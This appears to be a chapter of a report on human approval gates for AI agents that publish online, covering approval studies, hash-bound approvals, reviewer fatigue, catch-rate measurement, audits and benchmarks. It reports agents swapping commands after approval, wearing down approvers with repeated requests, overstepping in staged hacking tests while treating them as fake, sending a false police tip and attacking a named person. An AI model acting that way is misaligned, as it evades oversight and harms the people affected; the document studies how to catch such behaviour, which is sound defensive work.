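The closest experiment on approval by topic is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as sending or publishing information.

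The group with rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve each action and 54% for the group with the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decision, and participants tended to say yes when the agent asked.

One of the unrequested actions was a public post saying that the user was travelling. People approved it in 7 of 34 cases when they reviewed every action, 13 of 44 when a model referred actions to them, and 15 of 31 when they had set rules. The third group is not quite comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for publishing didn't see the request. Counting the four participants who weren't asked as having blocked the post still gives an approval rate of 43% (15 of 35).

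Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. The experiment also can't show why this group approved more. Perhaps people who have already set a rule feel they have dealt with the risk. All three groups felt about equally in control, so an operator's feeling of control is poor evidence that the reviews are working.

### Tying the approval to the text

A reviewer's approval offers no protection if the agent can change the post afterward. Software can prevent this by comparing the post's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, at approval and at publication, since changing even a comma produces a different hash.

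Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe a system that works in three steps.

1. Before the review, the software saves the evidence that the reviewer will see and notes which version of the publishing rules applies.
2. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the post. The software records the decision in a log that nobody can alter, along with the hashes of the text and the evidence.
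3. A separate program, which holds the only password for publishing, computes the hash of the text it is about to publish. If the log has no matching approval, it refuses.

If the reviewer corrects a name, the record includes the old text, the correction and the new text, and the account can publish only the new text. This restriction also matters legally because the EU's labelling exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the review.

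Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system's check for missing approval steps on 999 artificial workflows, and it made no errors. They also rebuilt the records for 271,035 past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions. The recomputed hash matched in all 252,386 cases with a saved text. These tests show that the bookkeeping works, but not that reviewers make good decisions or that the system would withstand a determined agent, because nobody has yet compared it with a working approval system.

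In the same records, one rule for translations would have let short passages on low-risk subjects skip human review if they passed some automatic checks. It would have avoided about 8% of the reviews, but reviewers had changed about 63% of those passages. Many of the changes that Bindschaedler and colleagues could classify were improvements in style, so the 63% figure doesn't measure harm. Still, the rule's designers evidently misjudged which translations needed human review.

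Kodathala and colleagues go further by never letting the agent resend the action. Their gateway stores the original command, shows it to the user, and runs the stored copy after the user approves it on a phone. In simulations, an agent could always substitute a different command if the approval covered only the session, but never if it covered the exact command. Using a phone instead of a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference, but the simulated attacks never tampered with that computer's display.

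Existing tools often don't ensure that only what the user approved will run. Of the eight approval mechanisms where Kodathala and colleagues could measure this, three ran only what the user had approved, one did so partly, and four could run something else. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a July study of six agent frameworks, found another gap. In all five frameworks with an approval step before the action, another action could go through while the person was still deciding.

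For an AI account, the hash should cover the destination and the account name as well as the text. Otherwise the agent could take a paragraph that a reviewer approved for its blog and post it as a comment that tags the person it criticises. Each approval should also expire and work only once. A hash doesn't cover the content behind a link, so an image that a post loads from another website could change after the review. The harness can prevent this by saving its own copy of the image.

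### When the reviewer doesn't answer

If a post goes out because the reviewer didn't reply, nobody has reviewed it, and the gate has only delayed it. From silence alone, the software can't distinguish a reviewer who has no objection from one who is asleep, ill or too busy. Treating silence as consent also lets more posts go out unread when the reviewer has more to read, which is when mistakes are most likely.

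Treating a reviewer's silence as refusal blocks harmless posts as well as harmful ones. Suppose an account submits 20 posts a day and its reviewer works only on weekdays, so that 40 of the week's 140 posts get no answer. If 5% of posts are harmful and each harmless post is worth 10 units, dropping those 40 posts loses 380 units of benefit. If each harmful post would do 1,000 units of lasting harm, dropping them also prevents 2,000 units of harm, which far exceeds the loss. But if each would do only 100 units, the rule prevents just 200 units of harm, and publishing all 40 posts would be better.

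While the reviewer is away, the operator can openly place less harmful posts under a hold. The operator can also keep unanswered posts until Monday. Essays will lose little value by then, but the reviewer will start the week with 60 posts to read, including Monday's.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

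The experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the developer site Hyrax, the testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Like a blog post, a plan takes some reading and comes up less often than a command. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at finding dangers.

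Many people stop approving actions manually as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to JC AI Wiki, the share rose to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching it. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the setting to suit preferences they already had.

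People sometimes approve an agent's actions out of habit or hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that participants became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure. An operator should therefore be wary of software that uses past approvals to decide which posts no longer need review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user had received a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. The study concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything.

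An agent can make fatigue worse by asking repeatedly. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that kept sending requests to an imperfect approver always got one approved eventually. Limits on requests reduced its success rate to between 45% and 60%. The researchers assumed the approver's error rates, but they found no request limit in any of the seven agent tools where they could test for one. This is another reason to limit the queue and to count all versions of a post together.

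### Errors that look fine

Review that looks careful can also fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations instead of looking for evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but contained a hidden error. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

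Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so this doesn't prove that participants would have caught more errors by reading more slowly.

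The result suggests that a reviewer who sees "All automated checks passed" above a draft may read it less carefully. The harness could instead list what the checks don't cover, such as whether an accusation is true.

Experts also miss planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They missed false statements about as often as missing information. These messages resemble posts more than computer code does, because the reviewer has to judge whether fluent text is correct.

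A clearer record of an agent's work doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how Microsoft's Magentic-UI shows users what it has done. In a test with 12 people, the new version helped them find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old version that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A test this small could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but the result is a good reason to test a review page before trusting it.

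### Why rare harms are harder to catch

Most of the experiments so far used a much higher proportion of bad cases than a reviewer would normally see. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, while an AI account might produce one harmful post in a hundred. People are worse at finding things that are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 for visual searches, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do.

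Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students decided whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. The students knew how common the cancerous cells were, so part of the effect may have been a sensible response to the odds, but the extra misses are still a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

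Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the group missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did. A majority vote makes errors more likely whenever each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

Letting any one reviewer block a post would be safer. If three reviewers each missed 51.1% of harmful posts and their errors were independent, only 13% of harmful posts would get past all three. In practice, their errors would overlap, because they would read the same persuasive text and all expect it to be harmless. The rule would also stop more harmless posts and take three times as much work.

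### One reviewer and 1,000 posts

At three minutes a post, one person can review 160 posts in eight hours without a break. If a group of accounts produces 1,000 posts a day, that reviewer can cover 16% of them. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours of work a day and require more than six full-time reviewers. One person reviewing all 1,000 in eight hours would have 29 seconds for each post, less than the 33 seconds that volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took to judge a single action with the best interface.

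Which posts the reviewer reads therefore matters a great deal. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 posts are harmful, and a reviewer who takes three minutes per post has the same 80% catch rate and 5% false-stop rate as before. Suppose also that the automated check that flags posts has the same error rates as the fast filter in Claude Code's auto mode. In review by topic, the reviewer reads all 120 posts that discuss a named person, including 6 of the 10 harmful ones.

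| Posts reviewed | Number read | Hours | Harmful posts stopped | Harmless posts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 50 | 8.0 | 50 |
| A random 160 | 160 | 8 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Those that a check flags | 94 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Those about named people | 120 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 |

Reviewing only flagged posts works almost as well as reviewing everything, for about a tenth of the work. But this depends on how accurately the check flags posts, and the filter's error rates were measured on coding commands. If the check flagged only half of the harmful posts, the reviewer would stop four of them, fewer than with review by topic. Choosing posts by topic is more predictable, but it would miss a leaked password in a post that names nobody. An operator could send both groups to the reviewer, but there could be as many as 214 posts, too many for one person unless at least 54 posts are in both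 groups.

Humans have less to review when a system is better at identifying its own doubtful work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 posts, the difference would be 96 reviews, or nearly five hours.

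Never reviewing unflagged posts is also risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of the unflagged cases raised this to 25. When the AI caught every error that AI could in principle detect, the numbers were 21 and 27, so ordinary review helped more when the AI was weaker.

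In the example with 1,000 posts, the reviewer would have time to read 66 unflagged posts a day. The reviewer would rarely find a harmful one, because fewer than one a day would get past the filter, but over time these checks could reveal a kind of harm that the filter always misses.

### Is review only a formality?

The results so far give some support to the view that human review is a formality that lets an operator say someone checked. Whether a particular review is worth having depends on how many harmful posts it catches. At some level of risk, review beats both publishing a post unread and blocking it, but only if the catch rate, d, satisfies

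d > f + c(B + L) / (BL)

Review is no use for any post, however risky, unless the reviewer catches more than 25% of harmful posts. This minimum uses the earlier values for the benefit of a harmless post (B = 10), the lasting loss from a harmful one (L = 1,000), the cost of a review (c = 2) and the false-stop rate (f = 5%). If L is 100 instead, the minimum is 27%.

The testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands fall well short of this minimum, so their review can fairly be called a formality. The doctors are close to the minimum. The programmers, at 39%, are above it, though they spent more than three minutes on each task. The volunteers with the best interface in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 76%. They also rejected 14% of harmless requests, which raises the minimum for them to 34%, but they are still well above it. These groups did different tasks, so the comparison is rough,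 but it shows that review can be useless or valuable depending on how an operator sets it up.

Feedback is probably the most promising improvement after better information. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their work had turned out. The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% afterwards, although practice may explain some of the gain. Any extra alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one trouble-free task in between.

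An operator can give reviewers regular feedback by planting known harmful posts in the review queue and telling them the right answer after each one. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 users of a medical image-labelling app. A third of the cells users saw were practice cells, mixed in with the unlabelled ones, and users learned the answer to each practice cell immediately. One in five of the unlabelled cells was cancerous. When one in five of the practice cells was also cancerous, users missed around 35–40% of the cancerous unlabelled cells. When half of the practice cells were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

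Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, at least for groups. With the less helpful practice cells, a vote among nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine people's probability estimates and correcting for their tendency to guess too low reduced this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Without averaging, the same correction made individuals miss more cancerous cells, so an operator with one reviewer shouldn't rely on it.

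Planted posts take up some of the reviewer's time. If they made up a third of the 160 posts that one person can read in a day, the reviewer could still read 107 real posts, enough to cover the 94 flagged in the example. The harness must delete each planted post after the decision, or a reviewer who approved one by mistake would publish it.

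## Measuring which harms a gate catches and misses

Planted posts show how often a reviewer fails on cases written as tests, but not how many real harmful posts have already gone out. To find those, an operator has to search the published posts, because no gate produces a list of the posts it should have stopped.

### What to measure

The catch rate compares the harmful posts a gate stopped with its misses, the harmful posts it let through:

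catch rate = harmful posts stopped / (harmful posts stopped + misses)

The false-stop rate is the share of harmless posts that the gate holds or blocks. If a gate stops 500 posts out of 10,000 and 460 of them are harmless, 92% of its stops are mistakes, but its false-stop rate is about 4.6%.

Time to discovery runs from the publication of a miss until someone who can respond learns of it. For Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, it was 72 days, going by the dates in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Averages of this measure are misleadingly low because they leave out the misses that nobody has found. Suppose an operator has found five misses, each within two days, while another 15 are still online and undiscovered. The average is two days or less, but it covers only a quarter of the misses. The share of all misses found within a day, a week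 and a month is a better measure, though it requires an estimate of the total number of misses.

The harm-weighted catch rate weights each harmful post by the lasting loss it would cause. It is the loss that the stopped harmful posts would have caused, divided by the loss that all the harmful posts would have caused. Suppose that, of ten harmful posts, nine give a wrong date, with a lasting loss of 1 unit each, and one reveals a home address, with a loss of 1,000. A gate that stops only the nine wrong dates has a catch rate of 90% and a harm-weighted catch rate of 0.9%. A gate that stops only the address has rates of 10% and 99%.

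An operator who can't estimate each loss can sort the posts by severity and report a catch rate for each level. Anthropic had a model grade the actions of coding agents from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. A similar scale for posts might run from stating a wrong date to revealing the address of someone in hiding.

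### Why misses stay hidden

A gate's own records aren't enough to calculate its catch rate. Reviewers learn which of the stopped posts were harmful, but unless someone also examines the posts that went out, the records don't distinguish misses from harmless posts. This is a form of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues named in 2017, where past decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

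D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software could improve its decisions. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid it, but there was no repayment record to check when the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused. Bail decisions leave the same gap, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up for trial (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

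When a gate screens posts, the operator mostly lacks information about the ones it let through, because the harm often happens where the operator can't see it. This differs from loan and bail decisions, where the missing information is about the people who were turned down. If software blocks posts and nobody reviews the blocked ones, the operator also doesn't know how many of the blocks were correct.

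Two gates can have identical records of stopped posts but very different catch rates. If each stops 500 posts, 40 of them harmful, but one misses 2 harmful posts and the other misses 200, the first has a catch rate of 95% and the second 17%.

Auto mode's published 17% miss rate has the same problem. Anthropic measured it on 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the test excluded any action that nobody noticed. If such actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%.

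A later comparison has a similar weakness. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety software had flagged, so both figures omit any harm the software missed. People may also have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

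Unless the records contain everything that influenced the decision, it is not safe to fill the gap by assuming that a released post is as likely to be harmful as a stopped post with similar wording. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who know more about a case than the file contains, and finds that the data then often narrow down the answer but don't settle it. Similarly, a reviewer might stop an accusation because she happens to know the person it names. The file contains only the text, so it doesn't show that a nearly identical post about a stranger, which she approved, may be just as false.

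### Reading a sample of what went out

The most direct way to estimate how many harmful posts a gate misses is to read a random sample of the posts it released. Suppose an account writes 10,000 posts. The gate flags 500, and reviewers find that 40 of these are harmful. An auditor then reads a random 950 of the 9,500 released posts, or one in ten, and finds two more harmful ones. This suggests the gate missed about 20, so it caught an estimated 40 of 60 harmful posts, or 67%.

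That estimate rests on two posts, and the count could easily have been one or five by chance. The 95% range for the number of misses is about 2 to 72, which puts the catch rate between about 36% and 94%. The operator can conclude little more than that the gate catches some harms and misses others.

If the auditor had found no misses, the estimated catch rate would have been 100%, but up to about 30 misses would still be plausible. As a rule of thumb, when an event doesn't occur in n random trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, and 3/950 of 9,500 posts is about 30. With 30 misses, the catch rate would be only 57%.

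Lawyers face the same difficulty when searching millions of documents for the ones relevant to a lawsuit. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways of estimating what share of the relevant documents a search has found. In one scenario the true share was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%. Webber also warns that people who evaluate their own work have an incentive to take small samples, because a small sample is less likely to contain anything they missed.

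That incentive is strong in the example. If there are 20 misses, an auditor who reads 950 released posts has a 12% chance of finding none, while one who reads only 95 has an 82% chance of finding none and being able to report a perfect score. An operator should therefore always publish the range along with the estimate. To be 95% confident that there were fewer than five misses, the auditor would have to read about 4,300 posts and find none, which would take about 215 hours at three minutes per post.

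A sample with a small advertised margin of error can still leave a gate's catch rate very uncertain. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes sellers of legal search software for advertising a margin of "±2%" when they mean only that they took a random sample of 2,400 documents. A random sample of 2,400 from the 10,000 posts would contain about 14 of the 60 harmful ones. If the gate had stopped ten of those 14, the range for its catch rate would be about 42% to 92%.

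An auditor can estimate the number of misses more accurately in the same hours by reading a larger share of the posts that the gate nearly stopped. Suppose that 16 of the 20 misses are among the 950 released posts with the highest risk scores. Reading 475 of these and 475 of the rest reduces the typical error from about 13 misses to about 9. The auditor still has to read some low-scoring posts, because posts with a kind of harm that the gate can't detect at all will probably score low.

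Auditors also make mistakes, which distort the catch rate if they overlook a larger share of harmful posts in one group than in the other. If they overlook 20% in both groups, the true totals are 50 stopped and 25 missed, and the catch rate is still 67%. But people overlook more when harm is rare, and it is much rarer among released posts. If auditors overlook half of the harmful released posts and 20% of the harmful stopped ones, the gate has missed 40 and its catch rate is 56%. An auditor who wrongly labels one harmless released post in 950 as harmful adds ten nonexistent misses to the estimate, so a second person should check every post that the first calls harmful.

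Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models overlooked a batch of transcripts, so the company ran a second search of about 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that finds only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, and known incidents are probably easier to find than unknown ones.

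One of the four dated from January and went unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The article notes that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about it. Like the small sample, this gives operators an incentive not to look for incidents.

### Planted posts

Testers who plant harmful posts know which posts the gate should stop, so they can count its misses directly. If a gate stops 83 of 100 planted posts, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 74% to 90%, far narrower than the interval from auditing 950 real posts. Planted posts can also test the gate on harms so rare that an audit might not find any.

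The measured miss rate depends heavily on which posts the tester plants. Auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's collection and 81% in an independent test. That test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic gives the same warning about the 7% miss rate on attacks that Apollo Research designed to defeat the classifier.

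If a test's mix of harms differs from what the account really posts, an operator can partly correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose a gate catches 95% of leaked passwords and 50% of false accusations. On a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 72.5%. If nine in ten of the account's real harmful posts are false accusations and the rest are leaked passwords, it catches 54.5% in use. The weights have to come from an audit or from past incidents, and they can't account for a kind of harm that nobody thought to include in the test.

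A planted post is also no longer useful as a test once someone has used it to improve the gate. Apollo therefore tested the improved classifier on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, but let through about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught.

Staged tests are least reliable for measuring the agent's own restraint, because the agent may realise it is being tested. In September 2026, Anthropic had models attempt a simulated hacking exercise that they could complete only by breaking its rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Whenever Mythos 5 did so, it correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. The test software was also designed to provoke bad behaviour. Both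 features probably make the rates too high, but a model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual, which would make them too low. Such exercises are more useful for discovering what can go wrong, and Anthropic describes its staged case studies of misbehaving agents as concrete examples that let developers measure similar failures.

### Silent runs and replays

An operator can run a new gate silently before letting it block posts. The software records which posts the gate would have stopped, but the harness publishes them anyway. This lets the operator measure false stops without the new gate blocking any harmless posts. Harmful posts also go out, so an existing gate should keep blocking posts during the test.

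Silent running is especially useful for comparing two gates, because only the posts on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the old gate caught 40 harmful posts, and the new gate would have stopped 300 posts that the old one released, nine of them harmful, and released 200 that the old one stopped, four of them harmful. The new gate would therefore have caught 45 harmful posts, and nobody has to read the 9,200 posts that both would have released to know this. The catch rate remains uncertain because the total number of harmful posts is unknown. It would rise from 67% to 75% if there were 60, but only from 40% to 45% if there were 100.

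Unlike a person, software can also judge last month's posts as though they were new. D'Amour notes that once a loan officer has decided a case with an AI's help, nobody can observe what that officer would have decided without it.

A silent gate never blocks posts, so the agent has no reason to reword one and try again, as it might once blocking is turned on. A human reviewer may also read less carefully when they know their decisions have no effect.

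One way to test a gate is to give it the record of a real incident and see whether it would have stopped the agent. Anthropic did this with three of the break-ins by its models. Its cyberattack filters would have stopped all three, and auto mode would have stopped two. A monitor that also read the models' reasoning would probably have missed one, because that reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. With only three incidents, a gate that stops them all could still have a true catch rate of about 30%.

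More incidents would narrow the range, but the known ones aren't a random sample. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 incidents it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This probably reflects which company publishes such details more than whose agents misbehave most. A gate that did well on these cases might still miss the incidents that companies never noticed or described.

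### Complaints

The operator doesn't have to search for complaints, and they can arrive quickly. Scott Shambaugh published his account of MJ Rathbun's attack within about a day. Complaints also come from people who know things an auditor doesn't, such as whether an accusation is true.

But people can complain only if they have seen the post, recognised the harm and found out whom to tell. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip. People whose photos OpenAI's agents uploaded had no way to know that strangers could open them. A gate judged by complaints can therefore look most effective against the harms that victims are least able to notice.

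An operator can estimate what share of a gate's misses go unreported by comparing complaints with a random audit. If the audit finds ten misses and people had already complained about four of them, then people complain about roughly 40% of misses. The operator should estimate this separately for each kind of harm, since the share will be very different for public insults and leaked files.

### Sorting the results by kind of harm

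A gate's overall catch rate can hide a complete failure to catch one kind of harm. Suppose someone has read all 10,000 posts in the example, found 60 harmful ones, and sorted them into four kinds. The loss figures are invented.

| Kind of harm | Harmful posts | Stopped | Catch rate | Lasting loss per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a named person | 18 | 12 | 67% | 100 |
| Private data | 10 | 9 | 90% | 300 |
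| Falsehoods sent to authorities | 2 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Harmless singly, harmful in number | 30 | 19 | 63% | 5 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 67% | |

The harm-weighted catch rate is 57%. If the gate had stopped both false reports to the authorities and two fewer repetitive posts, its ordinary catch rate would still be 67%, but its harm-weighted rate would be 86%.

It is hard to decide which posts count as attacks on a named person, because an auditor needs the agent's sources to judge whether an accusation is fair. The attacks that auditors plant are often too crude to be a good test. A better test is a fair post about a real dispute, with the real names replaced by invented ones and one claim added that the sources don't support. Complaints are more useful for this kind of harm than for any other, because many people search for their own names.

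The operator knows the account's own passwords and keys, so software can count leaks of them by searching every released post rather than a sample. Planted posts with dummy keys test whether the gate recognises the format of a key. Leaks of addresses and photos are harder to count, because an auditor often can't tell whether a detail was already public. The auditor also has to check all the posts about a person together, since private details may be spread over several.

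Falsehoods sent to authorities are so rare that a random audit will probably miss them. If an account sends five messages to police forces and regulators among 10,000 public actions, an auditor who reads a random one in ten has a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. The operator should read every message to authorities separately from the random sample. That requires a log of submitted forms and emails as well as posts, because a list of the model's blog posts would not have included the Philadelphia tip. Test messages should go to a copy of the form that the operator controls, so that the test doesn't send the police a false report.

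Some posts do harm only in number, like the thousands that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki. An auditor who judges posts one at a time will record none of these as misses, so the auditor needs to count floods instead. One way to find them is to pick destinations at random and look at everything the operator's agents have sent there. The most informative measure is how many posts get through before the gate stops the rest. If agents send 400 messages a day to a small site and the gate reacts after three days, the flood counts as caught, but 1,200 messages have already got through. To test this, the operator can send floods of posts at different rates to a private copy of a site, including some slow enough to stay under any daily limit.

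These kinds of harm also overlap. A hundred copies of one false accusation are both an attack and a flood. The operator should decide in advance how to count them so that one incident doesn't dominate the catch rate.

### Several gates in a row

Multiplying two gates' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. If one gate misses 17% of harmful posts, the other misses 20%, and their errors are independent, 3.4% of harmful posts get past both. If their errors overlap fully, every harmful post that the better gate misses also gets past the other, so the combined miss rate is 17% and the weaker gate adds only false stops.

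Most pairs of gates fall between these two cases, because some posts are hard for both gates. Suppose 80% of harmful posts are obvious, and the gates miss 5% and 7.5% of them. The other 20% are subtle, such as an accusation with a plausible but misleading source, and the gates miss 65% and 70% of those. Overall, the gates still miss 17% and 20% of harmful posts. Multiplying those rates would suggest that 3.4% get past both gates. But even if the gates' errors are independent within each group, 9.4% of harmful posts get past both gates, and nearly all of these are subtle.

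In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the paid testers were less likely to catch a command if auto mode had also missed it. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. According to Anthropic, they caught six. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

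An operator should test a second gate on the harmful posts that the first one misses. A check that catches only 30% of all harmful posts may be a better addition than one that catches 80%, if the 30% are kinds that the existing gate misses. For example, a check that counts posts per destination can stop a flood of posts that a text check has passed.

The arrangement of the gates matters as much as the overlap in their errors. The 3.4% figure assumes that every post must pass both gates. Often, however, a reviewer sees only the posts that software has flagged, and can release them. A harmful post then gets out if the software fails to flag it or the reviewer approves it. With the same error rates and independent errors, 34% of harmful posts get through, which is worse than either gate alone. The operator may still prefer this arrangement because it saves reading time and lets the reviewer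 release harmless posts that were flagged, but it should not count as two layers of protection against misses.

### Benchmarks for posting and messaging

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts two pioneering benchmarks in 2023 and describes a broad, highly fragmented field by early 2026. It also notes that older tests of language models are not enough, because they cover harmful text but not harmful actions.

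Several benchmarks include public actions. *ASTRA* (2025) describes SafeArena, which gives web agents 250 harmful tasks, such as posting vaccine misinformation on public forums. This measures whether an agent will do harm when a user asks for it. If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for MJ Rathbun's attack, so SafeArena would have revealed little about that case. ToolEmu, which *ASTRA* also describes, comes closer to that case because it tests vague instructions. In one test, a user asks an agent to "check the balance" and the agent transfers money.

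*HAS-Bench* (2026) evaluates agents that work with people. A language model judges each of the agent's actions, and a run scores zero for action safety if any action was unsafe, even if someone later corrected the result. This suits posts with a low r, where a correction comes too late. But an error that someone fixed at once and a leak that nobody can recall both score zero, so the score can't serve as a harm-weighted catch rate. The judge's instructions cover sending personal data to the wrong people and taking irreversible actions without a warning, but their examples of irreversible actions are deletion, overwriting and releasing resources. A judge that followed these examples closely could pass an agent that published an accusation without asking.

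The grading instructions in *CONTRA* (2026), which tests configurations of agents that users can personalise, fit publishing better. Graders must assess how reversible the agent's actions were, treat harm to relationships as a form of irreversible harm, and judge the agent's decisions separately from their results. In one example, an agent is criticised for sending an email without confirming an ambiguous list of recipients. Judging decisions separately is useful because a reckless post may happen to do no harm. If a spam filter stops a false police tip, a test that measured only results would record no failure.

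Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 are relevant here. *DelegationBench* is about when an agent should ask before acting, and *Says Block, Still Acts* is about agents that judge an action unsafe but take it anyway. The second problem matters for any test that shows a model a draft and asks whether it should be published. A model that answers "no" may still publish the same draft in the middle of a task, so a test of restraint has to record what the agent does.

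Most of these benchmarks test the agent, not the gates around it. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that the largest group judges agents in closed test environments after they have acted, so it can't stop a harmful action before it happens. The paper offers software that intercepts actions, along with two more sets of scenarios, of 300 and 630, that focus on accidental harm and disguised commands. Even when a test measures interception, its catch rate applies only to its own scenarios, as the two very different results for auto mode showed.

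Closed environments also leave out everything that happens after publication. Nobody in a sandbox reads a post, copies it, acts on it or complains about it, so the test can't measure r or the time to discovery. Scoring one run at a time misses floods that build up over weeks and across many agents. An operator can still use the scenarios as planted posts and run them through the account's own harness and gates with the publishing credentials removed.
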